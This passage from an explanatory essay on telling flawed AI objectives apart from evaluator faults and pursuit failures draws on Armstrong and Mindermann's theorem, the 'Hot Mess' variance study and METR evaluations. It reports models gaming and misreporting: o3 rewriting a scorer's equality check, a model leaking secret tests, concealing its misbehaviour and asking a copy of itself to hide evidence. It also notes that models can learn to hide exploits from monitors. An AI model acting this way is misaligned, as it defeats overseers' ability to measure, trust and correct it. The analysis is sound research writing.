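| Fixed rule | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Ignores the rewards and waters heavily only on hot days |
| Designers' goal, badly pursued | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher reward on cool days and the lower on hot days |

All four agents act identically, so an engineer couldn't work out from watering records which one she has. The rational agent has a flawed objective, because its goal is to water heavily on hot days. The agent with the designers' goal has a pursuit failure.

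The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy regardless. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching it for longer doesn't help. They also show that, whatever someone does on the agent's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the loss at least half as large as the worst loss any policy could cause.

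### Why the simplest pair doesn't help

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. They argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can produce the agent's behaviour by running one on the other. A pair that fits the behaviour therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
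2. The rational agent in the table needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, and its planner is a short loop that finds the largest number.
3. The anti-rational agent needs only two changes of sign, and the fixed rule needs only a reward of zero.
4. These three pairs are therefore always among the simplest that fit.

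Suppose the shortest description of the computer's behaviour takes 10,000 bits, and each of these additions takes at most 100. The three pairs then take at most 10,100 bits each, and no other pair can take much less than 10,000. An engineer who prefers simpler pairs might pick one of the three or remain undecided, but simplicity gives her no reason to pick the true pair.

Simplicity also does little to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function together fit the agent's behavior, reversing both gives another pair that fits and has only a slightly longer description.

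The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that expresses the true pair in one character. The result therefore applies to languages, including ordinary ones, that can briefly express basic operations such as changing a sign or finding a maximum.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the planner-reward pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the three simple ones. For a human, it would have to record how strongly each bias affects each decision, and people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational. They argue for this but don't prove it. The conjecture is less convincing for a designed machine, whose planner may be a five-line loop. Even then, simplicity would do little to rule out the reversed version of that machine.

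Some critics think the argument proves too much, since the same construction would imply that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. Others accept that simplicity isn't enough in physics either, and add that the simplest way to predict a person may not involve a planner and a reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly judge one another's aims and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. An engineer has an advantage over an ordinary observer because she may have the specification and can look inside the machine.

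### What the inside of an agent can reveal

A poker hand from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix shows how this helps. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may call his bet because she wants the money and trusts the odds that he doesn't have the tens, or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he does. Her aims in the two cases are exact opposites in this hand, but with the matching belief, each leads her to call.

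Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who reads her program can tell which aim she has.

This works only if the variable labelled as a chance of winning really represents one. Kripke's argument about malfunction raises the same difficulty for any physical machine. The difficulty is serious for a brain or a trained neural network, where nobody has labelled the parts, but less so for a program whose designers can explain what each variable is for.

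Engineers can use this kind of access to run four tests. They can rescore the outcome on separate machinery, repair a suspected fault, ask the agent how it ranks an exploit, and change how much it searches.

### Scoring the outcome on separate machinery

An engineer can score the suspicious outcome with a second evaluator, written by someone else from the same specification and run on a different kind of chip. If the scores differ, at least one evaluator departs from S. In the greenhouse with the stuck bit, the second evaluator would return 20 instead of 84, and a hand calculation would show which is right. In the greenhouse that counts total weight, both would return 55, so the engineer can rule out an evaluator fault on this outcome and suspect the objective or the agent's pursuit of it.

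She should score both the real harvest and the one the agent predicted. If the two evaluators agree on each harvest but both score the real one lower, the error must be in the prediction.

She would need to run o3's kernel again, because its recorded time is in doubt. According to a comment o3 wrote in the code, the kernel does the real computation when it can't find the scorer's answer, so a scorer that hid its answer from the kernel would probably record an ordinary speed. In another of METR's examples, o3 replaced the operation the scorer used to check whether two results were equal, so every comparison succeeded. A separate scorer that o3's code couldn't alter would reject the wrong results.

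This kind of disagreement shows that the original score depended on access to the scorer. We still have to check the specification, S, to learn whether it prohibited that access.

The test can also miss a mistake that both evaluators share, a weakness it has in common with redundancy as a defence against hardware faults. Shared mistakes are a particular concern when the second evaluator is another language model. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that larger models tend to make more correlated errors, even when different companies built them. And if the evaluator is a trained network with no written specification, there is nothing from which to build a second implementation.

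### Repairing the suspected fault

If the engineer replaces the faulty memory cell and the computer switches to moderate watering, the fault helped cause the wrong choice. If the computer doesn't switch, the cell may have been harmless, or another flaw may remain. She can find out by trying every combination of repairs. In the greenhouse with both the stuck bit and the wrong formula, the computer chooses moderate watering only after both repairs. Two suspected flaws require four runs, and ten would require 1,024.

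A changed choice proves little if the engineer designed the repair to produce it. Subtracting 100 from the score for heavy watering would make every version of the greenhouse computer water moderately, including the one whose formula was already right. A repair is informative only if it restores a part to a standard she can justify separately. The evaluator should match S, a prediction should match what happens, and S should match what the designers want.

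She also has to change one thing at a time. METR found that o3 exploited the task or its scoring in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another. On the second collection, o3 could see the whole scoring function, which may have prompted the exploits. But METR notes that those tasks may have been harder, and that different software connected the model to them. The comparison can't show that hiding the scoring function would stop the exploits.

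METR came closer to a controlled repair when it changed the instructions for a single task. If o3 exploited the task because nobody had told it not to, filling this gap in the specification should have changed its behaviour. METR tested four added instructions, running o3 20 times with each. Three of them told o3 either to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. These made almost no difference, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. The fourth presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 exploited it in 14 of 20 runs.

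METR's human testers could earn more by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one case in which a person used the kind of exploit it saw from the models. This suggests that the task instructions were clear enough for people to understand. The comparison is imperfect because people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

These results count against the idea that an incomplete task description caused the exploits. Judged against the prompt, o3 has a flawed implementation, because the prompt stated what the user wanted and o3 did something else. But METR thinks the behaviour probably came from training that rewarded exploits, in which case the training objective was flawed. The same exploit can therefore get either diagnosis, so an investigator has to choose whether the prompt or the training objective counts as the specification before applying the test.

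Generalising from one task and one model is also risky. In a later evaluation, METR (2026) wrote that the wording of the instructions and the surrounding prompts can influence how often a model cheats.

### Asking the agent beforehand

The engineer could have the greenhouse computer rank two harvests, a heavy one of watery tomatoes that nobody will buy and a lighter one that will sell. A computer that maximises total weight will rank the watery harvest higher even given this description, so its objective is flawed. If the computer ranks the harvest that will sell higher but still waters heavily, the implementation is more likely to be at fault.

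Once an agent with a rare evaluator fault has scored the plan that triggers the fault, it ranks that plan first. An investigator who questions the agent only after that could mistake the fault for a flawed objective, so she has to question it before its search finds the plan.

The answer is useful only if it comes from the same ranking that controls the agent's actions. With a simple planner, she can call the evaluator directly. A language model answers in text, and training may have taught it to give answers people approve of, regardless of how it acts when given a task.

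METR tried a version of this test with o3, but asked after the model had produced its plan. When METR asked whether the plan to return the scorer's own answer matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its exploits were what the user wanted.

The ten answers make it hard to attribute the kernel exploit to ignorance of what the user meant. Ignorance could plausibly explain the behaviour of older systems, such as the AI that circled in the boat race, because they had no general knowledge of boats or of what people expect from a race. But METR asked o3 about the user's ranking, not its own. The answers fit a model that has learned to pursue high scores, but they also fit one that exploits scorers out of habit, regardless of how it judges the plan.

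A better test would describe an exploit and an honest solution, ask the model which it would choose, and then give it the task in a fresh session. This would still leave some doubt, because a model may treat the real task differently from the description. METR suggests that models might treat its tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

In one task, METR allowed models to use only a small set of programming operations, and they often used forbidden ones. METR left this task out of its results because it couldn't tell whether the models had learned to break such rules for a higher score or had forgotten the instruction. Asking a model to restate the rule during a run could help distinguish the two. If it can't, it has probably forgotten the rule, which is a pursuit failure. If it restates the rule correctly and then breaks it, the violation needs another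 explanation.

All of this relies on honest answers. In its 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence.

Investigators can compare a model's answers with its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. METR built a classifier to find reasoning about exploits, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past requests to o3. METR reviewed the flagged reasoning and found that it closely matched what the model described in its output. This is a reason to take o3's own account of its exploits seriously. METR warns, however, that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to hide its exploits instead of giving them up.

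### Varying the amount of search

The engineer can also vary how many plans the agent compares and see when the wrong choice appears. The computer that counts total weight can choose wrongly between just two schedules, and more search won't fix that. A rare evaluator fault, by contrast, may show up only in a very large search.

A sudden failure in a large search is evidence of an evaluator fault, especially if it happens on one chip and not on another. But an objective can also be sound for ordinary plans and badly wrong for extreme ones, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The engineer still has to score the winning plan on separate machinery to tell which fault occurred.

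Extra computation can instead go into repeating the same judgement and averaging the answers. Hägele and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They collected 320 answers to each question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The random part of the error shrank in inverse proportion to group size, while the consistent part stayed the same.

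An error that disappears when the engineer averages many attempts probably comes from the agent pursuing its objective unreliably. An error that remains could come from a flawed objective, a false belief that the agent holds on every attempt, or a repeatable hardware fault, such as the one in Facebook's processor core.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know which kind of error dominates as AI systems improve. They call a system a "hot mess" if its failures are too inconsistent to serve any goal. To measure this, they gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

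$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. If it answers 8 and 12 equally often, it has no bias and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 1. If it answers 10 and 14 equally often, its squared bias and variance are both 4, so its incoherence is 0.5.

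The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The multiple-choice tests used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. In all these settings, the variance share rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this result. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that happened to be longer than the median were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar.

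Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

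This is good evidence that current models often fail in their pursuit of a goal, but it doesn't show that flawed objectives are rare. Every task had a clear correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none involved a seriously misspecified reward. They split the bias further:

$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

The first term is the average gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective. The second is the gap between that objective and what the designers intended, so only the second measures a flaw in the objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that the second term would come to dominate if the objective were badly specified, because better models would reduce the other errors but not this one.

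Variance is also a weak guide to whether a system has a goal. In the coding tasks, an agent that passes a test in a fraction $p$ of its runs has an average error of $1-p$ on that test. The variance is $p(1-p)$, so the incoherence is $p$. Suppose an agent passes the test in 27 of 30 runs and fails the other 3 because it deliberately sabotages its work. By this formula, 90% of the error is due to variance, even though every failure served the same purpose.

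*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar objection, using the example of a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. Almost all of the model's error is incoherent, but it could still pursue a harmful goal. By the same measure, a rock is extremely coherent because it always does the same thing. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that a model with such small errors would put people in a much better position. He also expects measured trends to predict the failures of future systems better than thought experiments do. His reply is reasonable if the measured error covers everything people care about, but a test with known answers may not detect a goal that the model would pursue only outside the test.

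### Ability that an agent doesn't use

An agent may do badly at a task because it can't do better or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow. Their measure of *goal-directedness* is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{E[R_{\text{actual}}]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{able}}]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

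Here $R$ is the result of the task. The subscripts stand for the model's actual result, the result of random choices, and the result the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five simulated blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a careful model would measure each block several times. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how well the model could measure by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulation predicts an average of 17.4, and the model's actual towers average 16.8, the model has achieved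 1.8 of the possible 2.4 centimetres of improvement over random, for a score of 0.75.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most didn't fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and built a poor tower anyway. Encouraging the models to try hard only slightly narrowed the gap between their abilities and their performance.

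A low score indicates that the agent failed to pursue the goal in its prompt. A high score with a bad result is more useful for locating the fault. If an agent understands the situation, uses its abilities fully and still reaches an outcome that its designers reject, the fault most likely lies in the goal they gave it.

The measure assumes that a small task reveals a model's full ability. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model might find the larger task more motivating or might not see how to combine the parts. They also measure only the goal in the prompt. Training may have taught a model to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and a model that pursued those aims perfectly would seem to put little effort into building towers. As with o3, the cause could then be a flawed training objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model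 Agents (2026)* examines models' internal representations as well as their behaviour, which is the kind of additional evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies is needed.

### When exploits change the measurement

Estimating what an agent could have done is harder when it exploits the test. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

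METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
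|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how often the model does what people asked. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so this method, which gives the lowest figure, may understate its ability. Counting exploits as successes treats skill at breaking the test as skill at the task. Excluding attempts that used exploits removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

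The figures also depend on what METR recognises as cheating. Its definition covers exploiting bugs in the test and using strategies that the task prohibits, so applying it requires a specification as well as a record of what the model did. Some cases remain doubtful. In the 2025 tests, models sometimes tried to read the answers to a programming contest in a place that didn't contain them. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training, though it conceded that this may not really be cheating.

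Detection is imperfect too. METR once searched a set of runs by an older Claude model for exploits by checking unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two real exploits, the transcript reader alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more. Because the methods disagreed so much, METR thought it might have significantly underestimated the number of exploits.

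METR could learn more about Sol's ability by applying the repair test to the evaluation, closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again. If Sol then solved them, it hadn't needed the exploits, and the 11.3-hour figure would be too low. If it failed, the exploits had made up for a lack of ability, at least on those tasks.
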